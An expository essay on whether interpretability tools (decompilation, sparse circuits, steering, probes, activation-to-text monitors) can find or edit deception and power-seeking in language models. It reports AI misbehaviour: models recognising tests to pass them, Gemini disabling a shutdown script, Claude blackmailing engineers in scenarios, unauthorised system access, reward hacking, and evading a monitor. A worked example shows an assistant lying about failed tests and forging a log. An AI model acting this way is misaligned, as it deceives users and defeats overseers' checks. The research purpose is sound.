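Theorists had conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that a short RASP program can solve. A network that works on inputs longer than those in its training data must have learned something like a general rule, and in 17 of 22 cases decompilation found one. A network that breaks down on longer inputs has probably learned a patchwork of shortcuts, in which case there is no short program to find. Huang and colleagues see failures to decompile such networks more as a finding about the networks than as a fault in the method. When they required programs to match the networks only at the training lengths, some of these networks did decompile, but others still didn't.

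If the same pattern holds in large models, a model that deceived people according to a general rule, such as "mislead whenever the truth would block the goal", would be a good candidate for decompilation. It would also be more worrying than a model that deceived through a collection of unrelated habits, because the rule would carry over to new situations. A model with only unrelated habits might have no program to recover, so this method would have nothing to edit.

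However, a failed decompilation doesn't prove that a network has no program to recover. Five of the networks for formal languages generalised but didn't decompile. Among the bracket networks, those for depths of 2, 4 and 12 decompiled, but the one for depth 3 failed because the researchers couldn't linearise its layer normalisation. It would be strange if that network alone had no simple algorithm. An auditor who failed to decompile a model with this method would not know whether the model had no such algorithm or the method had failed to recover it.

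Networks can also do the same job in different ways. The programs for depths 2 and 12 give opening and closing brackets unequal weights, which makes them more complicated than the program for depth 4. Two networks that copy strings with no repeated pair of neighbouring tokens yielded quite different programs. Huang and colleagues say that programs from different training runs are often similar, but an edit designed for one network needs checking before anyone uses it on another.

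The researchers don't expect a whole language model to reduce to a short program, because its training data is too varied. They are more hopeful about recovering sub-programs for particular jobs. One of their programs copies a list without repeated letters, such as Q M Z. Its first step records, at each position, the letter that came just before, so the position of M records Q. Once the network has written Q, the second step finds the position that recorded Q and outputs the letter there, which is M. Other researchers have found attention heads, known as induction heads, that do essentially this in real language models. So at least one recovered program has a counterpart in much larger models, although nobody has yet decompiled it from one.

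### Training a network to be readable

Decompilation works on a network that has already been trained. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead changed the training to make the network easier to interpret. They started from the fact that ordinary transformers are dense, meaning that almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to thousands of others and usually takes part in many unrelated computations.

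The OpenAI team trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream (each channel is one number in the stream's vector). This discourages the network from spreading one concept across many places.

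They then looked for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. They wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes (single neurons or channels) that could still do it. The algorithm froze every other node at its average value over the training data, so a circuit that passed was sufficient for the task. To check that it was also necessary, the team froze the circuit and left the rest of the network running, and performance dropped sharply. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

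A circuit of this kind is less general than a D-RASP program in one respect: as Huang and colleagues point out, circuits are usually specific to a particular input template and length. But Gao and colleagues' models had learned to predict real Python code, which is much closer to what a language model does than sorting lists.

### How a sparse transformer closes a string

In Python, a string must close with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. The sparse model's circuit for matching quotes has 12 nodes and 9 connections and works in two steps.

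First, two neurons in the earliest layer process the token that contains the opening quote. One detects quotes, with a positive output for either kind. The other classifies the quote, with a positive output for double quotes and a negative one for single quotes.

A single attention head in layer 10 performs the second step. An attention head computes a query for the current token, plus a key and a value for each token so far. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of its value the head copies to the current token. In this head, the quote detector supplies the key and the quote classifier supplies the value. The head therefore skips the string's contents and copies the opening quote's type to the end of the string, where the model outputs the matching quote.

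This is about as complete as explanations of neural networks get, but it uses only 9 of the 41 connections between the circuit's components and the rest of the network. Some nodes have the same meaning across all the training data, while others also respond to other things. Changing one of the latter could affect code that has nothing to do with quotes.

A second circuit shows more clearly that a recovered algorithm can predict a model's failures. This circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole context to measure nesting depth, and a later head applies a threshold to that average. Gao and colleagues predicted two failures from this algorithm, and both occurred. They expected a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment to raise the average,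 making the model close a simple list with two brackets. They also expected a very long nested list to dilute the average, making the model close it with one.

The bracket program from Huang and colleagues also averages over the whole context, but it compares the brackets with the start marker, whose share of the average shrinks at the same rate as each bracket's as the string grows. The sparse model's circuit uses a fixed threshold, so it fails on long lists. The two methods could look equally reliable on short inputs, but anyone who could read the algorithms would know which one to trust on longer inputs without testing either.

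The explanations got less complete as the tasks got harder. The team could only partly explain how the model tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. In their account, one attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and another later uses the name to look up the type. Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day, and the team had picked those three because they looked simple. Commenting on Leo Gao's announcement of the paper (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits, since a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

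### Bridges to ordinary models

Sparse models are also so expensive to train and run that companies are unlikely ever to build frontier models this way. One workaround is to use a sparse model as a readable stand-in for a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two with bridges, small learned maps that convert one model's activations into the other's. They placed a bridge before every attention step and every MLP. During training, they also ran hybrids, in which the computation starts in one model and switches to the other, and adjusted the sparse model until the hybrids gave nearly the same output as the dense model alone.

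With bridges in place, a researcher can choose an edit in the sparse model, where the channels have readable meanings, and apply it to the dense model. The team tried this twice on a four-layer dense model. In the first test, they gave it a string that opened with a double quote, then shifted the sparse model's quote classifier towards the value for a single quote and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. The second test used a line of code ending in "return True", which should be followed by a new line, whereas "while True" should be followed by a colon. The matching edit made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker.

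Of all this work, the bridges come closest to the kind of editing that safety would need, because they use an explanation found elsewhere to edit an ordinary model. The evidence is still thin. Gao and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with at least partly successful editing. The two tests measured only how likely the target token became, which is weak evidence of a real internal change, just as it is with steering.

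They also suggest a way to apply the method to frontier models without explaining everything in them, which is to train a sparse model with bridges on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception, refusal or goal-seeking. The result might support a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This would depend on whether a small sparse model can imitate the relevant part of a frontier model closely enough, and no experiment so far has tested that on a behaviour more complicated than punctuation.

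### Gao's argument for full understanding

In December 2025, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team at Google DeepMind had moved away from complete reverse-engineering. Leo Gao, writing for himself rather than for OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Gao compares fully understanding a model to using a debugger. A programmer who relies on print statements sees only a little of the program at a time and may piece together a misleading picture. A debugger shows what the program is doing and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Full understanding helps most when different explanations predict the same behaviour. Gao's example is a model that might be scheming, which means pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate. A scheming model could pass every behavioural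 test that an honest model passes, so researchers would have to examine its internals to tell the two apart.

The comparison to a debugger makes interpretability seem somewhat easier than it is. A debugger displays variables that a programmer has already named, whereas a network's variables have no names, and most of the work is identifying them. But researchers did identify them for the quote and bracket circuits, and studying the bracket circuit then exposed failures that ordinary testing could easily have missed.

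Gao also argues that understanding lasts longer than fixes that merely work, which matters because future systems will probably look very different from current ones. A programmer who switches settings until a bug disappears can't predict when it will return without knowing why the fix worked and which changes would break it. OpenAI gives a related reason in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). Reading a reasoning model's written chain of thought helps spot deception today, but the company considers full reliance on it brittle because the written reasoning may stop being informative.

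Gao thinks progress on such an open-ended project can be measured in two ways. The first is to replace a model's activations with the values that a written explanation predicts and check how much performance suffers. The second is to test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient, ideally by causal scrubbing, a strict method that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures. Gao treats this as room to improve and proposes working up from weaker measures. However, researchers have little incentive to do so, because a result that meets a stricter standard may look no more impressive than an older one.

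There has been progress on the weaker measures. A 2022 study explained how a small language model picks the right name to complete a sentence. The circuit it described contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and it left out the MLPs. The sparse models do tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao concedes that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the newer circuits come from models that OpenAI trained to be readable.

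Gao doesn't expect the current methods to scale directly to frontier models. In Gao's plan, a fully understood model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's first language model, would teach researchers a lot about how to build an understandable GPT-2. They might find the same motifs in many models, as happened with induction heads, and then design methods that use less compute by looking for those motifs. Gao's announcement set the longer-term target at a fully interpretable model around the level of GPT-3. The plan is reasonable, but it depends on large models reusing the motifs of small ones, and no one has shown such reuse for anything like a goal or an intention to deceive.

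### Partial signals and hidden thoughts

Several replies to Gao's post supported it, and one commenter added an argument relevant to deception. Many practical safety approaches find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimise against it. Suppose a developer has a detector that catches most lies, and trains a model to set it off less often. The model can improve its score by lying less or by lying in ways the detector misses. Training rewards both equally, so the developer may end up with a model whose lies are harder to detect. The commenter also said that using the signal to choose between methods is safer than training on it, but only slows the problem down.

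On this view, full understanding could stay useful for longer, because a developer who sees why the model lies can correct the cause, and because deception could go unnoticed in fewer parts of the model. Another commenter thinks the first commenter understates the danger, since a capable model might encrypt its thoughts and pass every test while an overseer could read none of them.

This is probably the best reason to prefer complete algorithms to partial ones for deception in particular, since nobody expects a network to hide how it closes quotes. But the argument works only if the understanding is close to complete. A recovered program that matches a model on 90% of inputs is also a partial signal, and a developer who trained against it would face the same problem on the other 10%.

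### Can anyone understand a whole model?

The most critical commenter asks what full understanding would mean. If it means that a person can answer any question about a model, it looks impossible, because the world is detailed, models learn much of that detail, and no one can hold it all in mind. Gao could say that the person only needs to look up what each question requires. The commenter replies that this doesn't help, because being sure of an answer requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the model that would change it. This problem applies to the question of whether a model would ever deceive its developers.

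The commenter points to two effects in real networks that make it hard to reach even answers that are well supported but not certain. Some attention heads push against the output that the rest of the network favours. Networks also often repair themselves, so that when a researcher disables one component, others compensate. A component can then look unimportant in a test even though the network normally relies on it. The commenter was more optimistic before these effects caused trouble in practice. Self-repair did not prevent the sparse circuits from being tested, since freezing them damaged performance and the rest of the network didn't make up for it. It is much less certain that the same would be true of frontier models.

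The commenter adds that anyone who settles for well-supported answers is no longer doing "ambitious" work. But the commenter wants this research to continue, and thinks much of it is more likely than the alternatives to apply to very different future systems. The two sides may disagree more about the stated goal than about what researchers should do next.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), another response to Gao and Nanda, proposes training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. The paper agrees with Gao that networks build complicated things out of simpler parts and that good explanations must use this structure, but it considers the bottom-up route indirect and possibly hopeless. To keep the assistant's answers readable, one part of it compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and a second part answers questions using only that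 list. The list could later become something more structured, such as logical formulas, which would bring the approach close to symbolic approximation. The approach would avoid the limits of human memory, but people would have to trust the assistant, and a short list may omit exactly the concepts that would reveal a model's deception.

### Good enough to debug

Another option is to give up on a single program for the whole model and look for explanations good enough to debug it. A commenter who works in mathematics asked Gao whether a model might have a correct explanation for each small region of its inputs but no explanation that covers them all. Such local explanations could be acceptable for debugging. Transformers rely heavily on continuous quantities and overlapping mechanisms, so a collection of local explanations may describe them better than a single program.

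Debugging in this sense requires finding the mechanism behind a fault, changing it to remove the fault without affecting anything else, and showing that the repair holds for every input in a clearly defined set. The last step is stricter than any test in the experiments so far. Huang and colleagues accept a program after testing a random sample of inputs, and Gao and colleagues measure average performance on a task. A guarantee would need a proof or an exhaustive search for counterexamples, and the standard attention mechanism makes both difficult.

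Such a guarantee applies only to inputs in the chosen set. For the quote circuit, the set could be all Python strings up to a certain length, and a developer could write down exactly what counts as a correct repair. For deception, the developer would have to specify in advance the situations in which a model might mislead someone, and a model that deceives strategically is most dangerous in situations nobody thought to include.

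## The case for steering, monitoring and training instead

Many researchers who work with deployed models don't think safety can wait for such guarantees. They favour tools that require far less understanding of the network, such as steering its activations in a chosen direction, monitoring them for signs of trouble, or training the model further. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic used to aim for complete explanations, but both have since moved towards this view. Their best argument is that these tools are already useful on frontier models, whereas symbolic edits have so far changed numbers, lists and simple sentences.

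### How to make a steering vector

A steering vector is usually a layer's average activation on examples that show a property minus that layer's average activation on examples that don't.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the property is that the model treats the prompt as a test:

| | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that look like tests | (5, 1), (7, 3), (6, 2) | (6, 2) |
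| Prompts from ordinary users | (1, 3), (3, 3), (2, 3) | (2, 3) |

The steering vector w is (6, 2) − (2, 3) = (4, −1). If a new prompt produces the activation (5, 2), subtracting w gives (1, 3), which looks like the activation from an ordinary user's prompt. Subtracting half of w changes the activation less, to (3, 2.5).

The vector also picks up any other difference between the two groups. If the second number tracks politeness, then the test prompts happened to be slightly less polite, and subtracting w makes the new prompt seem more polite as well as less like a test. The researcher can reduce this problem by choosing examples that differ only in the intended property, but that is hard for something as broad as deception.

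### Edits that adapt to the input

A fixed vector changes every activation by the same amount, even where no change is needed. In the example, a typical ordinary prompt has the activation (2, 3). Subtracting w gives (−2, 4), which is unlike any activation in either group.

A learned low-rank edit avoids this by first reading the activation. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Adapter Representation Interventions via Energy Calibration*, write it essentially as

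new h = h + γU(Vᵀh + b)

where V reads a few numbers off the activation h, b shifts them, U writes the result back along a few directions, and γ sets the overall strength. "Low-rank" means that there are only a few such directions. Researchers learn U, V and b from examples of correct answers and leave the model's weights alone.

With a single direction, take V = (−1, 0), b = 2, U = (1, 0) and γ = 1. For the activation (5, 2), the part in brackets is −5 + 2 = −3, so the edit changes the activation to (2, 2). For (2, 3), it is −2 + 2 = 0, so nothing changes. The edit always sets the first number to 2 and leaves the second, politeness, unchanged.

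Yu and colleagues give evidence that real models need edits that adapt to each question. For each question a model got wrong on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, they subtracted the activation for the model's wrong answer from the activation for the right one. These corrections varied so much in size and direction that no single vector could match them all. Their method trains several low-rank edits and applies the one that makes the model most confident, or none if a small trial edit has too little effect on the later layers.

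This brings steering closer to constituent surgery, which also changes an activation by an amount that depends on what is already there. But steering doesn't require the researcher to name the fillers and roles, so the researcher doesn't know what the edit changed, even if it works very well.

A third option is to edit the features of an SAE. An SAE might rewrite the activation (5, 2) as 3 × (2, 0) + 1 × (−1, 2), where (2, 0) is a feature that people have labelled "this is a test". Setting that feature's weight from 3 to 0 turns the activation into (−1, 2). In a real model the features never add up exactly to the activation, so researchers often subtract only 3 × (2, 0) from the original activation, which keeps the part the SAE doesn't explain.

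SAEs can reveal features that nobody thought to look for, but changing a feature may not change the model's behaviour, even if the feature's label fits. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing it will steer the model.

### Steering a model that recognised its tests

The best-known use of steering on a frontier model involved Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic tested for misaligned behaviour before release. As Nanda describes the case, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. This is uncomfortably close to strategic deception, and it meant the tests no longer measured what Anthropic wanted to know.

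Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with this by steering. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains that the team's steering vector was the difference between the model's activations on just two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user. When the team subtracted this vector, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better, though researchers had worked on them for years, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions.

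The 8% is hard to interpret. Steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower, because the vector may have directly caused some of the bad behaviour. Nanda says a core difficulty of such work is showing that the behaviour changed because the model stopped treating the situation as a test, and not because of a side effect. A symbolic account could help by predicting what else should change if the edit had worked as intended.

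Anthropic used the vector for an audit, where a side effect makes one measurement less reliable, whereas a side effect in a deployed model could affect every user. The vector also exposed bad behaviour without removing any. The case is therefore strong evidence that crude edits can help researchers study deception in a frontier model, but much weaker evidence that they can remove it.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

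Nanda's team had reached its view partly through disappointment with SAEs, which it studied for much of 2024 in the hope that they would make any activation readable. For the first half of that year, the team tracked how accurately SAEs could rebuild activations from a small number of features, and it improved the scores. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but the team didn't know how much error was acceptable or what a somewhat smaller error would let anyone do.

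The team learned more when it put SAEs to practical use. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary one, but this mostly turned out to be false. SAEs did similarly poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. They were good for forming guesses about what might be happening inside a model when researchers had no idea, and they helped uncover a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, steering vectors and simple classifiers did better.

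Similar doubts apply to complete reverse-engineering. Nanda lists several obstacles:

- Networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts overlap, sometimes across several layers.
- Self-repair makes it hard to get clear results from experiments that disable a part.
- SAEs leave an error that shows no sign of going away.
- Methods for training readable models, such as the sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, show no sign of becoming cheap enough for frontier models.

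Existing tools work worst on the behaviours that now matter most. These behaviours occur in large models that act over many steps in complex environments, call outside tools and write long chains of thought. A recovered program for closing brackets describes how a network gets from one input to its next token. But an agent produces thousands of tokens, feeds each one back in as input, and reacts to what its tools return. Even a perfect account of each step could leave a researcher unsure why the agent disabled a safeguard.

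Nanda's team therefore recommends choosing a problem that matters for safety, finding a task on today's models that measures progress on it, and trying the simplest methods first. One of the team's investigations shows how much this approach can achieve. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems to solve on a computer and told it that the computer would shut down before it finished. The model could prevent the shutdown by disabling a script, and it sometimes did, even when the team had explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown.

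The team read Gemini's chain of thought and found that this behaviour, which looks like power-seeking as defined earlier, came from confusion over two conflicting instructions. Gemini sometimes put the maths first. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied. Editing a "self-preservation" variable would have targeted the wrong cause.

The method depends on choosing a good task, as Nanda admits. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. The shutdown investigation also relied on the chain of thought being informative and honest, which researchers may not be able to count on for much longer.

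### Anthropic's shorter horizon

That worry is one of the main reasons Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components. The team now focuses on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

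Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in its chain of thought. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, overseers will have to examine activations to find reasoning they could previously read.

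Real incidents have added to the pressure. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, because a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported another case from its own testing in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cites as causes poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

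Lindsey points out that investigations of such incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. For example, an investigator might want to know whether the model had noticed that the systems were real. This is a question about one run of one model, and the answer is useful only if it comes soon. Researchers who hope to explain a GPT-3-level model some years from now can't answer it in time, even if they are right about how networks work.

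### Reading activations instead of changing them

Monitoring is less ambitious than editing, because a monitor only has to detect that something is wrong. The simplest kind is a probe, a small classifier that reads activations as the model runs. A steering vector can serve as a probe. In the earlier example, multiplying each number in an activation by the matching number in w = (4, −1) and adding the results gives 22 for the average test prompt and 5 for the average ordinary one. A monitor could flag anything above the midpoint, 13.5, such as the activation (5, 2), which scores 18.

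Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies this idea to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing it as intended. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, studied three of the most capable open-source models on three common tests for agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. The rates are this high partly because Goodfire used a broad definition, which included copying a memorised solution when told to solve the problem.

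The researchers built a direction from the difference in average activations on simple, artificial code examples, then searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated it most. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another was about a program that hid information in its images so it could cheat at a later step. Neither is about a coding task, so the direction seems to capture something more general than the examples used to build it. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that chain-of-thought monitors had missed.

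Cost is another reason to prefer probes. Goodfire mentions that one investigation by Anthropic covered 481 million transcripts. People can't read that many, and having a second language model read them all is slow and expensive. A probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway.

But a probe can only detect what someone has trained it to find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended tool from Anthropic that turns activations into text. It uses two copies of the model being studied. One is trained to describe an activation in words, and the other to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The second copy can't recover important information that the description leaves out, so training pushes the descriptions to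 become more complete.

This loosely resembles DISCOVER, but a trained model writes the description in English from the activation alone, whereas DISCOVER needs a researcher to supply the fillers and roles. A researcher could also change a word in the description and have the second copy produce the altered activation. This would be a symbolic edit without a hand-made list of roles.

During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to back up these findings with independent methods because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or true. In principle, the two copies could come to use wording that helps them rebuild the activation but misleads a human reader. In the team's tests, though, the descriptions became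 more informative during training.

The Jacobian lens reads activations more directly. It estimates how small changes at a middle layer would affect what comes later, averages this over many token positions, and uses the result to translate activations into concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add mostly noise to the average, so they grouped similar activations and gave little or no weight to the groups that produced poor readings. The improved lens more reliably showed the intermediate values a model used in its reasoning, although they present this as an early result.

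Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey admits that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Such monitors can supplement other safeguards, but they are not reliable enough for a developer to rule out deception.

### Training as the rival to any edit

Editing deception out of a model has to compete with training the model to behave better. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained its models this way after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The paper's tests also gave models the chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

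The obvious first approach was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations much like the tests, but this helped surprisingly little. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics worked far better. The most efficient data was quite different from the tests, with a user facing the ethical dilemma and the AI only giving advice.

| Extra training | Tokens of training data | Average misbehaviour on the three tests |
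|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| AI behaves well in test-like situations | about 30 million | 15% |
| AI also reasons about its ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a user on a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on test-like situations reduced misbehaviour on the tests but didn't improve the results of separate, broader audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this dangerous, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Training on the advice data did improve the audit results, but the quality of that data mattered. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

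The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. None of this material was specifically about blackmail, but with enough of it the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

These results are impressive because no edit to activations has been shown to generalise this far beyond the examples used to make it. However, Sonnet 4.5, the model that recognised its tests, was one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on the test-like situations. That training may have taught it to recognise tests as well as to behave well in them. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

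Lindsey is less optimistic about training in general. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some of the evidence in *Teaching Claude Why* supports this view. In one of the sabotage tests, Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Its good behaviour had come to depend partly on the name, which nobody had intended. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered "what do you think?" differently from "what does Claude think?"

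Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how a model should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The two models ended up with different values. The same examples can therefore instill different values depending on what a model has already learned, so a developer can't tell from the examples alone which values the model acquired.

Training can carry over to new situations, but developers can't yet predict when it will. A symbolic approximation that showed what training had changed would be useful even if nobody used it to edit the model.

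### What this position concedes

None of these researchers think coarse tools are enough. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. Kutasov and colleagues don't know why some of their methods work, and say this limits how well they can predict the methods' behavior in new settings. They name mechanistic interpretability as one way to close such gaps.

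Nanda calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't want it to stop. Nanda's claim is about where an additional researcher would do the most good, and it depends partly on how soon extremely capable AI will arrive. Nanda's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that such AI will arrive in two to five. Someone confident that it will take much longer would have less reason to hurry.

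One commenter on Nanda's post objects that this way of choosing projects would have ruled out the most important discoveries in science, because Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them. Another commenter replies that the great majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Nanda's team grants that the most valuable insights may come from undirected research, and thinks some of the field should pursue it. But the team expects that too many researchers will choose it anyway because they enjoy it.

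Some researchers also work in both camps. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop the theory of causal abstraction, co-wrote Goodfire's work on probes. Lindsey's team works on monitoring and continues to do basic research on how models think and generalise.

Nanda would also welcome a complicated method, including one from ambitious reverse-engineering, if it demonstrably worked on a task that matters. An obvious trial for symbolic edits would be to stop a model like Sonnet 4.5 from treating its situation as a test, with fewer side effects than a steering vector made from one pair of prompts.

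## Whether deception and power-seeking can be written as symbolic variables

A symbolic edit that stops a model from treating its situation as a test would need a target, such as an internal variable for "this is a test". Nobody knows whether large models have clean variables for beliefs and goals, or whether deception and power-seeking are built from them. If they aren't, better methods for finding and editing variables won't help much, because the variables to edit wouldn't exist.

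### Why nobody has a list of variables

When McCoy and colleagues edited arithmetic problems, they knew the variables in advance because the numbers and operators were written in the prompt. They still had to choose a role scheme, but they could try several and see which fitted best. Even with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns where a network stores a variable, someone must first propose the variable.

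For deception, the variables would be beliefs and goals, which nobody can determine from the prompt. Smith and colleagues say that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts what it does. Any two of belief, desire and action then help to predict the third. If a dog wants food and believes that nobody is watching the plate, we can guess that it will take the food. Biologists can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they have a fair idea of what animals want. With a language model, researchers are unsure about both the beliefs and the goals, so many combinations of the two can explain the same action.

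A model's beliefs also shift with its context far more than a person's do. In a plain conversation the model only produces text, so there is no separate action to compare with its claims. Smith and colleagues add that beliefs may not have exact contents at all. Someone who has left their keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Similarly, there may be no fact about which of these a model believes: "this is a test", "this user isn't real" or "nothing here has consequences", because all three could predict the same behaviour in every situation anyone has tried.

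### A worked model of a lie

It is still possible to write down what a causal model of deception might look like. The one below is only an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has found it in a network. A coding assistant has run some tests, and they failed. The user, who will release the software only if the tests passed, asks how they went. The causal model has four variables:

- TRUTH is what the assistant takes to be true, here that the tests failed.
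- EXPECT is how likely the user is, in the assistant's estimate, to believe that the tests passed after each possible reply.
- WANT is what the assistant is trying to achieve, here the release of the software, along with a mild aversion to falsehoods.
- ASSERT is the reply it gives.

The assistant can claim that the tests passed, make that claim and attach a forged test log, stay silent, or admit the failure. It expects the user to believe that the tests passed with probability 0.9 after the claim alone, 0.95 after the forged log, 0.3 after silence and 0 after an admission. A reply scores 10 times that probability, minus 2 for each falsehood, and the forged log counts as a second falsehood. ASSERT is the reply with the highest score.

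| Edit | Bare claim | Claim with forged log | Silence | Admission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5.5 | 3 | 0 | A lie |
| TRUTH: the tests passed | 9 | 7.5 | 3 | −2 | A sincere falsehood |
| EXPECT: the user doubts bare claims (0.9 becomes 0.2) | 0 | 5.5 | 3 | 0 | A better lie |
| WANT: each falsehood costs 10 | −1 | −10.5 | 3 | 0 | Silence |
| WANT: the user should believe the truth | −1 | −3.5 | 7 | 10 | Honesty |

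Editing TRUTH is most like the edits that already work, since it swaps one fact for another. After this edit, the assistant no longer lies, but the user is just as misled, and the assistant might also stop trying to fix the bug. Editing EXPECT makes a claim without evidence unattractive, so the assistant forges a log. If it could not forge one, the same edit would make it stay silent. Making the assistant more averse to falsehoods also makes it stay silent, because silence still leaves some chance of a release.

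Of the four edits in the table, only the change of goal makes the assistant honest. Forcing ASSERT to be "the tests failed" would make this one reply honest, but the assistant's goal would still be the release, and it might pursue that goal another way, such as by deleting the failing tests.

The lie is a relation between the four variables: the assistant asserts something that contradicts TRUTH because of what it expects the user to believe. A researcher who searched this assistant for a single deception variable would not find one, even though the assistant has all the variables a lie requires.

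Other false statements could come from a much simpler mechanism. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice needs only one rule linking the name to the wrong answer. It might have no EXPECT or WANT variable that affects the answer, in which case editing those variables would not change it.

Smith and colleagues discuss a case that is harder to classify. A model summarised loan applications, and a second copy of it made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to fool the monitor or just picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues would guess the latter in such a narrow setting, but say only further investigation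 could tell. Someone editing the model would need to know which it was, because a habit of harsher wording involves no belief about the monitor to change.

### Power-seeking may have no variable of its own

Unlike a lie, which happens at a particular moment, power-seeking may be visible only as a pattern across many plans. Smith and colleagues describe such a pattern in chess. In a discovered attack, a player moves one piece out of the way so that a piece behind it can attack. A chess program that searches through possible moves may play discovered attacks so often that its opponents learn to expect them. But it need not contain a variable for discovered attacks, because the search can find each one separately. Smith and colleagues present this as a warning about detecting deception, though they don't think language models work in quite this way. The analogy seems to fit power-seeking at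 least as well.

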